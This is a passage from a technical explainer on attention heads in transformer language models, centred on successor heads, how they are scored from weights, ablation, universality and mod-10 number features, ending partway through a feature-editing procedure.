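# Successor heads and other recurring attention heads in transformer language models

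## What an attention head does and how its type is named

Attention heads are components of the transformer, the neural-network design behind most current language models. Each head moves information from earlier positions in a text to the current one. OpenAI's GPT-2 Small has 144 heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers, and larger models have many more. Some heads do a job that can be named. A successor head, for instance, responds to "Monday" by raising the model's score for "Tuesday" as the next word. The same head turns "2" into "3", "January" into "February" and "first" into "second".

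Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) introduced this type of head in *Successor Heads* and reported it in several families of language models. Most of their detailed work concerns one head in Pythia-1.4B, an openly released model with about 1.4 billion parameters. They label it L12H0, meaning head 0 in layer 12, with both numbered from 0. Their work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field that uses a trained network's weights and internal activity to try to work out the procedure it runs.

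### From tokens to logits

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and learns by predicting each next token from the ones before it. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) points out that this training objective doesn't specify how a model makes its predictions, so researchers have to examine its internal workings to find out.

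*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) provides the usual description of a transformer's internals. An embedding matrix $W_E$ turns each token into a vector, 768 numbers long in GPT-2 Small. This vector starts the residual stream, the running sum of vectors at each position. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its result back. Each layer has a set of attention heads and a feed-forward network (MLP) that works on each position separately. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix $W_U$ converts the final vector into logits, the raw scores for every token in the vocabulary, which the model converts to probabilities.

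Since the stream is a sum, one can isolate what any single component contributed to it. A head's output stays in the stream unless a later component cancels it. Elhage and colleagues start with a transformer that has no layers, whose logits are $W_U W_E$ applied to the current token. This model can learn that "Obama" often follows "Barack", but nothing that depends on an earlier word, because only attention heads carry information from one position to another.

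### Where a head looks and what it writes

Let $x_j$ be the residual-stream vector at position $j$. A head computes its output at position $i$ as follows:

1. It multiplies each $x_j$ by a matrix $W_V$ to get a value vector, $v_j = W_V x_j$.
2. It averages the value vectors, $r_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$, where the attention weights $A_{ij}$ are positive, add up to 1 and cover only the current and earlier positions.
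3. It multiplies the average by an output matrix $W_O$ and adds the result to the stream at position $i$.

The attention weights come from two further matrices. $W_Q$ turns the vector at the current position into a query, and $W_K$ turns the vector at each candidate position into a key. The better a key matches the query, the more weight its position gets. Elhage and colleagues noticed that the four matrices only ever act in pairs, so that the whole head reduces to

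$$h(x)_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j, \qquad A_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(x_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_j\right),$$

with $W_{QK} = W_Q^{\top} W_K$ and $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$. (They leave out biases and layer normalisation, a rescaling step, on the ground that both fold into the neighbouring weights, up to a variable scale.) The QK matrix decides which positions the head attends to. The OV matrix decides what it writes, given the position it attends to.

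Once the current position has given a certain weight to an earlier token, the effect on the output depends only on that earlier token. This makes the head easier to analyze, but it also causes errors. Suppose one head in a one-layer model has learned to complete both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Its QK matrix makes "in" and "at" attend to "keep", and its OV matrix raises the probability of both "mind" and "bay" when the head attends to "keep". The head must then also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues found such errors to be common in their small models.

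Multiplying the OV matrix by the embedding on one side and the unembedding on the other gives $W_U W_{OV} W_E$, a table with one column for every input token and one row for every output token. The column for "Monday" lists how much the head adds to each possible next token's logit when it attends to "Monday". With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the table has about 2.5 billion entries, too many to read, but a person checking whether a head increments needs only a few of them. A successor head has a large entry in the "Monday" column and "Tuesday" row.

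### How heads build on one another

A head in a later layer reads a residual stream that includes the outputs of earlier heads, and it can use those outputs in three ways. In query composition (Q-composition), an earlier output changes the later head's query, and so which keys the current position matches. In key composition (K-composition), it changes the keys, and so which queries an earlier position matches. In value composition (V-composition), it becomes part of the information that the later head moves.

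Induction heads, which continue a repeated passage, depend on K-composition. An earlier head marks each position with the token just before it, and the induction head uses that mark to determine where to attend. Two heads chained by V-composition behave like one additional head, which Elhage and colleagues call a virtual attention head. Its attention pattern and OV matrix are the products of those of the original heads. They suggest this may explain why they often see heads that attend one token back but none that attend two back, since two one-back heads in a chain produce the same effect.

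To find which heads compose, they score each pair from its weights. For K-composition between an earlier head $h_1$ and a later head $h_2$ the score is

$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2} W_{OV}^{h_1} \rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2} \rVert_F \, \lVert W_{OV}^{h_1} \rVert_F},$$

where the Frobenius norm $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. A high score means that the later head's keys pick up much of what the earlier head writes. The Q version transposes $W_{QK}^{h_2}$, and the V version replaces it with $W_{OV}^{h_2}$. In the two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues took apart, the only composition of any size was K-composition with a single first-layer head.

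Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, criticise the score for favouring the few directions in which the matrices are strongest, and for changing substantially under a routine preprocessing step that simplifies the weights. Their alternative ignores strength and measures only how much the directions one head writes to overlap with those the other reads from. The two measures rank pairs similarly across all pairs of heads in GPT-2 Small, with correlations between 0.84 and 0.89. Among pairs in the top 3 per cent on either measure, the correlations fall to between −0.25 and 0.19. Some of that fall is expected, because selecting extreme values weakens the correlation between any two correlated measures. But researchers would draw these top pairs in a wiring diagram, so a diagram based on one score needs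 to be checked by other means.

Such diagrams are meant to show a circuit. In *Zoom In*, an essay on image-recognition networks, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) define a circuit as a computational subgraph of the network, made up of features (directions in the network's activity that stand for something) and the weighted connections between them. In work on transformers, the parts are often whole heads and whole MLPs, which are coarser units than features. Gould and colleagues propose a short circuit for succession that runs from the embedding through the first MLP and one attention head to the unembedding.

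### Testing a head by removing it

A head's weights show what it would write if it attended to a given token, but not whether the model relies on that output. Researchers test for reliance by ablation, replacing the head's output with something uninformative and measuring how much worse the model's predictions become.

Zero ablation replaces the head's output with zeros. This is simple but crude, because later layers have adapted to a stream that normally contains the head's typical output, and the damage may come partly from the absence of that typical output. Mean ablation substitutes the head's average output over some set of texts. Resampling ablation substitutes the head's output on another text chosen at random, and the experimenter averages the results over several draws.

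There is also a choice of route. A head's output can reach the logits directly through the residual stream, or it can change what later layers compute. An appendix by Gould and colleagues gives a procedure for each case:

| Effect | What the experimenter does | What the model loses |
|---|---|---|
| Total | Replaces the head's output where the head writes it, and lets the rest of the model run | Both routes |
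| Direct | Runs the model unchanged, then swaps the replacement in at the very end | Only the route straight to the logits |
| Indirect | Replaces the output where the head writes it, then restores the original at the very end | Only the route through later layers |

The paper's main text describes the indirect procedure under the name "direct effect", but its appendix uses the names in the usual way.

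### Three ways of naming a head

Researchers name heads on three different grounds, often without saying which one they are using.

Some heads are named for their attention pattern. A previous-token head, for example, mostly attends to the token just before the current one. Such names are easy to assign by running the model on some text and recording the weights $A_{ij}$. But the pattern shows only where a head attends. When nothing matches, many heads attend to a default position, often the first token, and move almost no information from it. Elhage and colleagues therefore scale each attention weight by the size of the value vector at the attended position. Composition adds another difficulty, because the vector at that position may hold information that an earlier head moved there from elsewhere.

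Heads can also be named for what their OV matrix writes. Copying heads, which raise the logit of the token they attend to, are named this way, as are successor heads, which must favour the correct successor for more than half of the sequence tokens tested. These names do not depend on a choice of sample text, but they rely on a summary of a very large matrix, which can mislead. Elhage and colleagues detect copying by checking whether the eigenvalues of the OV table are positive, which roughly means that groups of tokens raise their own scores. They found that 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model pass this test, but warn that a matrix can pass and still lower the scores of some of the tokens it supposedly copies. An OV name also describes only what happens if the head attends to a token, not how often it does.

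The last basis for naming a head's type is what the model loses without the head. This is closest to what people usually mean by a component's job, but the result varies with the texts, the kind of ablation and the route through the model being measured. Ablation can also miss a head entirely if a second head does the same thing and makes up for the loss.

L12H0 in Pythia-1.4B shows that a head's OV matrix, attention pattern and ablation results can support different names. Judged by its OV matrix, it is a successor head, with a score eight times that of the next-best head in the model. Gould and colleagues measured how ablating it affected predictions on 128 random passages from the Pile, a large public collection of text. Succession accounted for 38.2 per cent of the head's reduction in loss. Much of the rest came from other jobs, such as completing acronyms. After "Microsoft Test Manager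 (", for example, the head helped to predict "MT". It also copied earlier tokens, and in some texts it favoured a later member of a sequence that was not the next one. A name based on ablation would therefore have to describe the head as polysemantic, meaning that it does more than one distinct job. These jobs cannot be identified from the attention pattern alone. The head may attend to a number in one passage and to the word "Defense" in another, but the attention weights do not show whether it will write a successor, an initial or a copy.

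This matters for any claim that a head type recurs. Heads in two models may have the same attention pattern but write different things, or write the same thing but differ greatly in their importance to the model.

### The universality hypothesis

The universality hypothesis holds that the same components turn up in separately trained networks. Olah and colleagues stated it as "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." They called the claim speculative and compared it to the three claims with which Theodor Schwann founded cell theory in 1839, the last of which turned out to be badly wrong, but they thought a strong claim was worth stating despite that risk. One reason they thought it might hold was that they had found curve detectors, units that respond to curved lines, in every non-trivial vision model they examined carefully.

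Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, distinguish a strong and a weak form of the universality hypothesis. In the strong form, models trained in similar ways all learn the same features and circuits. In the weak form, they share underlying principles, but each model implements them with features and circuits that are to some degree arbitrary. For attention heads, the weak form requires only that different models contain the same kinds of head, while the strong form requires them to have the same heads and use them in the same way.

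To test the two forms, they needed a task whose possible solutions they could list in full, so they chose combining operations in a mathematical group. One such group is the 120 ways of reordering five objects. The network receives two reorderings and must output the single reordering that equals one followed by the other. They trained small networks of two designs on seven groups, with four random seeds each, and worked out what each one was doing. Every network used the same algorithm. It stores each operation as a matrix, multiplies the two matrices, and scores every candidate answer against the product.

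However, several families of matrices can serve this purpose, and the networks differed in which ones they used. In 50 runs on the five-object task, with the same design but different seeds, most networks used two families and some used more. One of the six non-trivial families never appeared. The networks also did not reliably use the simpler families over the more complex ones. If they had, strong universality might still have been defensible. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that the evidence supports weak universality and counts against strong universality, but they studied tiny networks doing exact algebra and say they did not check whether the result extends to larger models with practical tasks. Gould and colleagues claim only weak universality for successor heads.

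If components recur across models, studying small models closely is a sound way to learn about large ones. Elhage and colleagues did their closest work on transformers with two layers or fewer, whereas GPT-3 has 96. If components do not recur, Chughtai and colleagues argue, researchers should put their effort into automated methods that work directly on large models. If only weak universality holds, researchers would know which kinds of head to look for in a new model, but they would still have to find each one and check what else it does.

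## Scoring a head for succession from its weights

To claim that a head type recurs, researchers need a test they can run the same way on any model. Gould and colleagues built one for successor heads that uses only a model's weights. It grew out of a narrower study by Gould, Ho and colleagues, *Mechanistically interpreting time in GPT-2 small*, which examined how that model completes "If today is Monday, tomorrow is" with "Tuesday". The study found that two attention heads were mostly responsible, and that the result extended to months and numbers. The later test gives a head every member of several known sequences and counts how often the head favours the next member.

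### The sequences and the table of logits

The test starts from the paper's succession dataset, a list of sequences covering eight tasks: numbers, number words ("one", "two"), ordinal words ("first", "second"), letters, days, abbreviated days, months and abbreviated months. Together they have 1,041 tokens. Every item must be a single token, because the tables that describe a head have one column per input token, and a word split into two tokens has no column. Tokenizers differ in which items they keep whole, so comparing models fairly also requires some care in choosing the list.

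The previous section described such a table, $W_U W_{OV} W_E$, which starts from each token's raw embedding. Gould and colleagues start one step later, from the token's vector after the model's first MLP, which they call MLP0. The result is the effective OV circuit:

$$W_U \, W_{OV} \, \mathrm{MLP}_0(W_E).$$

One column of it, say the column for "Monday", takes four steps to compute:

1. Look up the embedding of "Monday" in $W_E$.
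2. Pass it through MLP0 to get the MLP0 representation.
3. Multiply by the head's OV matrix. This gives what the head would write if it put all its attention on "Monday".
4. Multiply by the unembedding $W_U$, which turns that output into a logit for every token in the vocabulary.

(*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) has the same product in the opposite order, because it treats vectors as rows.)

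### From one token to a score

Let $\ell_t(u)$ be the logit in this table for output token $u$ when the head attends to token $t$. Let $S_t$ be the sequence that contains $t$, and $s(t)$ the token that follows $t$ in it. The head passes the test for $t$ if

$$\operatorname*{arg\,max}_{u \in S_t} \; \ell_t(u) = s(t),$$

that is, if the successor gets the highest logit of any token in the sequence. For "Monday", the logit for "Tuesday" must be higher than the logits for the other five days and for "Monday" itself. The successor score is the share of tested tokens that pass:

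$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{number of tested tokens } t \text{ that pass}}{\text{number of tested tokens}}.$$

Gould and colleagues call a head a successor head if its score is above one half.

The table below shows the calculation for an invented head and dataset. The dataset has two sequences, the numerals 1 to 4 and the four seasons. Each row is one input token. The matrix's rows and columns are swapped here to make the table easier to read. Bold marks the highest logit within the input's own sequence.

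| Head attends to | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | spring | summer | autumn | winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | **3.1** | 1.8 | 0.9 | −0.2 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0.3 | **2.2** | 1.6 | −0.4 | 0.1 | 2.6 | 0.5 |
| 3 | −0.9 | −0.3 | 0.7 | **2.4** | −0.6 | −0.1 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| spring | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.5 | **2.8** | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| summer | −0.3 | 0.2 | 1.3 | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.6 | 1.9 | **2.3** |
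| autumn | −0.6 | −0.1 | 0.2 | 1.0 | −0.7 | −0.2 | 0.8 | **2.5** |
| winter | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.5 | 0.2 | **1.1** |

The numeral 4 has no row because the list of numerals ends there. The seasons form a cycle, so the successor of "winter" is "spring". That leaves seven tokens to test. The head passes for 1, 2, 3, "spring" and "autumn". It fails for "summer", where it skips ahead to "winter", and for "winter", where it repeats the input. The score is 5/7, or about 71 per cent, and the head counts as a successor head.

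Each token counts once, so a long sequence affects the score more than a short one. The invented head is right on all three numerals but only two of four seasons, a difference that can't be seen in the pooled score. With a long enough list of numerals, a head could pass the threshold without handling the seasons at all. Successor heads are interesting because they work across several sequences, so it is useful to score each sequence separately. Lan, Torr and Barez (2023) do this for GPT-2 Small in *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*. Head 9.1 (head 1 in layer 9) scores 87.4 per cent on numerals and 90.6 per cent on number words. The average head in the model scores 3.3 per cent on numerals.

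Lan and colleagues use their own version of the score, so their figures may not be comparable with those of Gould and colleagues. They report a copy score of 59 per cent for head 9.1, which adds up to more than 100 per cent with its succession score. If the two scores cover the same tokens, they cannot both count only the highest logit. But the gap between head 9.1 and the average head is too wide to depend on such details.

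### Why the table starts from MLP0

A head in a middle layer reads a residual stream in which the raw embedding is only one part, and the head's OV matrix has adapted to such vectors. To score the head from its weights, the experimenter needs a stand-in for what the stream would hold at the position of "Monday". MLP0's output is convenient because the experimenter can compute it from the token alone.

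Ameisen and Batson (2024), of Anthropic's interpretability team, give some support for this choice in *Circuits Updates*. They repeated the work on an 18-layer model and noticed a sharp change in how the model represents these tokens between the embedding and the output of the first MLP. They also found that vectors taken from that output gave sensible results for heads in late layers, even though many more layers have added to the stream by then.

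Because the test starts after MLP0, MLP0 might already have turned "Monday" into something close to "Tuesday", and the head might only pass on the answer. The table would then overstate the head's role. Gould and colleagues checked this by looking at the output of MLP0 without the head, and it gave the successor less than 1 per cent of the time. So MLP0 prepares the token and the attention head increments it. As part of that preparation, MLP0 produces features shared by tokens from different sequences whose positions end in the same digit, which allows one OV matrix to increment them all.

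The stand-in is still an approximation, because the effective OV circuit leaves out what earlier attention heads add. In a running model, those heads may have moved information about the surrounding words to the position of "Monday" before the successor head reads it. Ameisen and Batson instead ran whole sequences through the model and recorded the residual stream after the first MLP, so their vectors could include whatever the first layer's attention heads had added. Both methods find successor heads, which suggests that the result doesn't depend heavily on whether this information is included.

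### Why only tokens of the same sequence compete

The column for "Monday" has about 50,000 entries in a model such as GPT-2, but the test compares only the seven for days of the week. One reason is that a head can also perform other tasks. L12H0 in Pythia-1.4B, for instance, also completes acronyms. Such a head may raise the logit of "M" when it attends to "Monday", perhaps by more than it raises the logit of "Tuesday". A test that compared all tokens would count this as a failure to increment, even though the head might do both tasks well in the texts where each is useful. Other parts of the model can also help establish that the next word should be a day, so the head only has to raise the logit of the right day more than those of the other days.

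Some tokens also belong to more than one sequence. "I" comes before "J" in the alphabet and before "II" in Roman numerals, but the head's output for "I" is the same vector in either case. Comparing scores within one sequence at a time shows whether "J" scores higher than the other letters and, separately, whether "II" scores higher than the other Roman numerals.

The drawback of this restriction is that the score ignores confusion between sequences. In the invented table, the highest logit in the row for 2 belongs to "autumn", the third season, but the head passes for 2 because the score compares only numerals. Ameisen and Batson used a stricter score, which they call a tally. It requires the successor to have the highest logit among the tokens of all their sequences. Under that rule, the invented head fails for 2 and its score drops to 4/7, or about 57 per cent. The stricter score can never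 exceed the other on the same table, because a token with the highest logit across all sequences also has the highest logit within its own.

Restricting the comparison also raises the score a head could get by chance. A head that ranked the candidates at random would pick the right day one time in seven and the right letter about one time in 26. A head that always favoured the same member of a sequence would do no better, since that member is the successor of only one other. A pure copying head would score zero, because the input token is among the competitors. The threshold of one half is well above all these scores, but it is a convention, and heads' behaviour does not change sharply at that point.

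### Cyclic sequences and the eigenvalue shortcut

Days and months need separate treatment because they have no last member. Gould and colleagues count "Monday" as the successor of "Sunday" and "January" as the successor of "December". These are probably the hardest cases for a successor head. Ameisen and Batson saw that their best head almost always lowered the logits of tokens that come earlier in the same list than the input. This helps for most tokens, because the earlier tokens are wrong answers. But the right answer for "Sunday" is the first day in the list, so a head that simply favoured later members over earlier ones would get it wrong. This error has little effect on the score, since a head that got only "Sunday" wrong would still score 6/7 on days.

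Cycles also help to explain why researchers can't detect succession by looking for positive eigenvalues, as Elhage and colleagues do for copying. (An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches a vector whose direction it leaves unchanged.) A table that copied every token perfectly would be the identity matrix, and all its eigenvalues would equal 1. A table that moved each day perfectly to the next would be a cyclic permutation $P$ with $P^7 = I$, since seven steps lead back to the same day. Its eigenvalues are the seven complex numbers

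$$\lambda_k = e^{2\pi i k/7}, \qquad k = 0, 1, \dots, 6,$$

which lie evenly around a circle, and only $\lambda_0 = 1$ is a positive real number. For the alphabet, which ends, every eigenvalue of a perfect successor table $N$ is zero: 26 steps carry every letter off the end of the list, so $N^{26} = 0$. Counting positive eigenvalues would therefore give the best possible successor head a very low mark. It makes more sense to check the entries that matter one by one, and the successor score does this.

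### Scores across models

Gould and colleagues report successor heads in models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters. These include Pythia models from EleutherAI, GPT-2 models from OpenAI and Llama-2 models from Meta, so the heads do not result from one developer's choices.

High scores are rare within a model. In Pythia-1.4B, L12H0 scores eight times as high as the next head. Since no score can exceed 100 per cent, the next head scores at most 12.5 per cent, and the model has exactly one successor head by this definition. The low average in GPT-2 Small also suggests that high scores are rare. The low scores of most heads show that the test is not too easy. If many heads had scored 40 or 50 per cent, one might suspect, for example, that the model's vectors for "Monday" and "Tuesday" were so similar that almost any matrix would turn one into the other.

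A head may also look good only on the sequences used to choose it, so Gould and colleagues tested Roman numerals, which are not among the eight tasks. The original Llama-7B, the predecessor of Llama-2, did poorly. Its head may have learned certain familiar sequences rather than how to increment in general, or the model may have had no clear representation of Roman numerals for the head to work with. Roman numerals are an awkward case because the smallest ones are also letters and "I" is an English word. Still, the result shows that a head with a high score on the dataset won't necessarily increment every ordered list.

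GPT-2 Large is the other exception. The paper lists it as having no successor head, although the much smaller GPT-2 Small has one. A score below one half doesn't show that GPT-2 Large can't count. Two or three heads might each handle some of the sequences, with none reaching the threshold. The model might instead rely on its MLPs, or it might have a successor head that works on inputs less like the MLP0 representation. Successor heads have been found in models from 31 million to 12 billion parameters, but some models in that range may lack one.

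### The replication at Anthropic

Ameisen and Batson chose their own sequences: numbers as Arabic numerals, Roman numerals and English words, the letters of the alphabet, and days and months in full and abbreviated form. Their main test therefore included Roman numerals, which Gould and colleagues had held out. For each head, they computed a table of logits with one row and one column for each of these tokens, then applied the stricter rule described above.

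The top head mapped about 80 per cent of the tokens to their successor, and the second about 60 per cent. Both would count as successor heads under the threshold of one half, and the first is much less dominant than L12H0 is in Pythia-1.4B. The authors ask readers to treat the work like preliminary results shared at a lab meeting, and they give few details about the model. The work is still useful evidence because a second team found the same kind of head in a model that Gould and colleagues had not studied.

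The tables also show patterns that a single percentage leaves out. When the top head attends to "1", the highest logit goes to "2". The next highest go to the second members of other lists ("two", "second" and "February") and to later numerals such as "3" and "4". The head therefore adds one to the token's place, but distinguishes less sharply between the lists the answer could come from. When the second head gets a number wrong, its answer is usually another number, as a numeral or a word. When it gets a day or month wrong, its answer is usually something else from the calendar. Some of these errors would disappear under the rule of Gould and colleagues, because answering "two" for "1" is wrong only if number words compete with numerals.

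These blocks led Ameisen and Batson to look for patterns that many heads share. They wrote out each head's table as one long row of numbers, stacked the rows for all the heads, and applied independent component analysis (ICA), a statistical method that splits data into a small number of underlying patterns that are as independent of each other as possible. If $M_h$ is the table for head $h$, the method looks for shared tables $C_1, C_2, \dots$ such that

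$$M_h \approx \sum_k a_{hk} \, C_k .$$

Each $C_k$ is a kind of "meta-head", and the weight $a_{hk}$ is how much of it head $h$ contains. They preferred ICA because they expected these weights to be sparse, with most heads containing little of any one pattern and a few containing a lot. ICA also allows several heads to contribute to one job, which they expected as well.

One component implements succession, with some spillover between related lists, so "1" leads to "2", "two" and "second". Another component returns the input, so "Monday" leads to "Monday" and "Mon". This component is called induction because induction heads copy the token they attend to. A few components carry only the input's category. One of these maps every English number word and numeral to a nearly even mixture of small numbers in different forms, from "0" to "fourth". On the opposite side of the same component, each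 Roman numeral lowers the logits of all Roman numerals.

The weights can be negative, so a head that lowers the logit of the token it attends to has a negative weight on the induction component. Ameisen and Batson point out that dictionary learning, a related method that would force the weights to be positive, would separate heads that lower this logit from heads that raise it.

The heads with the highest tallies also have the largest weights on the succession component. Both measures come from the same tables, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent measures would be. But the component analysis found succession as one of the main patterns without being given the order of the tokens. It also suggests that a head is a mixture of several patterns and is named for the largest one. The second-best head, for example, would be a mixture of succession and category.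 On this view, heads differ by degree, and a strict threshold imposes a cutoff on that variation. The tables contain only members of ordered lists, so this analysis could not have found functions such as completing acronyms, and it may miss most of what these heads do.

### What a weight score leaves out

The effective OV circuit describes the effect of a head that puts all its attention on one sequence token. In a running model, a head that attends to "Monday" with a weight of 0.05 adds only a twentieth of what the table shows, and a head that never attends to days adds none of it. The head must also attend to the right member of the sequence. After "1 2 3", it must attend to "3", because attending to "1" would lead it to favour "2". The successor score would be the same in all these cases. Lan and colleagues, who studied how GPT-2 Small continues whole sequences, concluded that the model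 also needs other heads to find the relevant token.

The score also doesn't depend on the size of the head's output. Multiplying the OV matrix by 0.001 would shrink every logit in the table a thousandfold but keep their order, so the score would stay the same. A head could therefore have a perfect score and make no noticeable difference to the model's predictions. A token passes whether its successor's logit leads by 5 or by 0.01, so a head that, after "2", raises "3" only slightly more than "4" and "5" gets the same credit as one that raises only "3". A token can pass even if the head lowers its successor's logit, as long as the head lowers the logits of the other members of the sequence by more.

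The product with $W_U$ captures only the head's direct effect on the logits. Ameisen and Batson point out that a head with a high tally may have much larger indirect effects that do something other than succession.

Choosing heads by their attention patterns has the opposite gap, because it ignores what the heads write. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) took this approach with three models of about a billion active parameters each, and the kind of head that mattered most for continuing a sequence was not the same in all three. In OLMoE, it was previous-token heads. That doesn't contradict the finding that successor heads recur, because a previous-token head may help a model continue a sequence without incrementing anything itself. Ablation can show how much a head with a high succession score contributes. When Ameisen and Batson ablated the heads in their model,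 the three with the highest succession scores were all among the five whose removal had the largest effect. The other two had low scores and were in much earlier layers.

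## How the model encodes a token's place in a sequence

A successor head has to map "3" to "4", "March" to "April" and "Wednesday" to "Thursday" with a single OV matrix. The matrix could in principle hold a separate rule for every token, but a simpler solution is possible if the vectors for "3", "March" and "Wednesday" share a component that means "third". Gould and colleagues propose that each MLP0 representation is the sum of two such components, one for the token's place in its sequence and one for the sequence it comes from.

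Let $p_i$ be the part for place $i$ and $q_s$ the part for sequence $s$. Multiplying a sum by a matrix is the same as multiplying each term and adding the results, so

$$W_{OV}(p_i + q_s) = W_{OV}\,p_i + W_{OV}\,q_s .$$

The first term can raise the logit of every token in place $i+1$, and the second can raise the logit of every member of sequence $s$. If each adds 2 when the head attends to "March", then "April" gets 4, because it is both a month and in fourth place. "Thursday", "fourth" and the other months get only 2. The head then needs one rule per place and one per sequence instead of one per token.

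If the second term raises all months equally, it does not change their order, and the successor score depends only on the first term. The scheme would also explain the spillover between lists that Ameisen and Batson saw.

### Splitting a vector into place and sequence

To test the idea, Gould and colleagues trained two matrices, a place projection $\pi_N$ and a sequence projection $\pi_D$. They required that $\pi_N + \pi_D = I$, so whatever one projection leaves out of a vector, the other must contain. If the vectors really are sums of two parts, the experimenter can take the place from one token and the sequence from another and get a third token. For example,

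$$\pi_N\, x_{\text{February}} + \pi_D\, x_{\text{fifth}} \approx x_{\text{second}},$$

where $x$ is a token's MLP0 representation. They trained the projections on random pairs of this kind to meet three goals:

1. The combined vector should lie close to the real one.
2. A decoder should read the right token from the combined vector.
3. The successor head should produce the same logits from the combined vector as from the real one.

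The second goal requires a decoder because the model's own unembedding does not turn an MLP0 representation back into its original token. For "first", it tends to give a likely next word, such as "time". The researchers therefore trained a linear map that converts MLP0 representations into a form the unembedding can turn back into the original token. This method recovered 97.4 per cent of 1,000 tokens held out from training.

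On 500 held-out pairs, the decoder recovered the right token from the combined vector every time, though the tokens in those pairs had probably appeared in other pairs during training. Roman numerals are a harder test because the training set had none. The researchers combined the place part of each numeral from I to XII with the sequence part of the first member of each other sequence. VII combined with "January" gave "July", and with "Monday" it gave "Sunday". They report failures only for I, V and X, which are also letters. For example, V combined with "1" gave "22", which is V's position in the alphabet. In informal tests, the place part of "triangle" decoded to 3 and that of "week" to 7.

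The results are worse when the successor head is given the combined vectors. If the head receives a combined vector for "second", its output should decode to "third". This happened for 90% of the held-out pairs, but for only 12.5% of the Roman numeral combinations. Random guessing among the dataset's tokens would be right about 0.1% of the time, so the head still gets some place information from the combined vectors. But the head increments Roman numerals well when it is given their real vectors, so the failure comes from combining parts of different tokens.

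Some of the head's wrong answers have the right place but the wrong sequence. Combining the place part of "II" with the sequence part of "1" should have produced "3", but the head gave "Third". Combining "VI" with "1" in the same way gave "VII" instead of "7". The place projection therefore keeps some information about the sequence the token came from. The decoder is insensitive to it, but the head's OV matrix converts it into logits.

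For a claim about successor heads, 0.90 and 0.125 matter more than 1.00, because the head is the component that is supposed to use the place part. These two results imply that the projections did not cleanly separate what the head reads. Training may have missed a clean split that exists, although the third goal rewarded finding one. Or the head may rely partly on information specific to a place in one sequence, in which case no pair of projections would completely separate place from sequence.

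### Features for the last digit

The projections do not show how the vector distinguishes third place from fourth. To find out, Gould and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns a list of directions and rebuilds each vector from only a few of them. With 512 directions, it approximates a vector $x$ as

$$x \approx \sum_{k=1}^{512} a_k\, d_k, \qquad a_k \ge 0,$$

where $d_k$ is a direction and $a_k$ is how strongly the token activates it. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises activations, so most of the $a_k$ are zero for any one token. Nobody labels the directions in advance. The researcher looks at which tokens activate a direction and tries to work out what it stands for.

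The training data was mostly the numerals from 0 to 500, plus number words, months, days and other sequence tokens. For each numeral, the researchers removed one direction at a time from the rebuilt vector, applied the successor head, and noted which removal most reduced the probability of the successor. The most important direction for 13 was usually also the most important for 3, 23, 33 and the other numerals ending in 3. On average, 58.5 per cent of the numerals with a given last digit had the same most important direction.

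The researchers trained the autoencoder 100 times and averaged the results to get ten mod-10 features, $f_0$ to $f_9$, one for each last digit. When they multiplied $f_3$ by the head's OV matrix and the unembedding, the logits of 4, 14, 24 and so on went up. Without adjusting the autoencoder's settings, they saw the same pattern in Pythia-2.8B and a version of GPT-2 Medium. They concluded that successor heads use similar features "in all cases", though these results cover only three models.

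An autoencoder can also produce directions that reflect the method more than the model, so the researchers looked for the features in two other ways. The first was a linear probe, a simple classifier that tries to predict the last digit from a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector. They trained it only on numerals. Its ten directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.71 with the autoencoder's features, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. When tested on 102 tokens from other sequences, the probe classified 94 correctly and failed on "January", "December", "Friday", "Saturday", "Sunday", "V", "X" and "XV".

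In the second method, the researchers ablated each neuron of the first MLP in turn and picked out the 16 that mattered most for incrementing the numerals from 0 to 99. Several of these fire at regular intervals as the numerals increase, most often at every tenth numeral. At least two neurons contribute to the feature for the digit 6, so a feature does not correspond to a single neuron.

They also checked whether ten is special by training probes for the remainder after division by every number from 2 to 25. The probe for 10 did best on the unseen sequences and tied for best on held-out numerals. The six worst probes on numerals were for the primes 7, 11, 13, 17, 19 and 23. The probes for 2 and 5 were also successful, but they add little because a number's last digit already determines its remainder after division by 2 or 5.

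The mod-10 probe did better on days than the mod-7 probe and better on months than the mod-12 probe, even though days repeat in cycles of seven and months in cycles of twelve. On the seven days, the mod-10 probe got four right and the mod-7 probe got none. On months, the mod-10 probe got ten right and the mod-12 probe got eight. All these probes were trained on numerals, so the mod-7 probe's failure shows only that days do not share a mod-7 code with numerals. Days could still have a separate mod-7 code, and later researchers found one.

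### Turning "fifth" into "seventh"

A probe can pick up information that the model never uses. To check that the successor head uses the mod-10 features, Gould and colleagues edited them and looked at how its output changed. If "fifth" contains $f_5$, then replacing $f_5$ with $f_7$ should make the vector behave like "seventh", and the head should answer "eighth". The calculation runs as follows:

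1. Compute $x$, the MLP0 representation of "fifth".
2. Measure how much of $f_5$ it contains, $k = \lambda\,(x \cdot f_5)$.
3. Swap the features: $x' = x - k f_5 + k f_7$.
4. Multiply $x'$ by the OV matrix and the unembedding, and compare the logits of the ordinal words.

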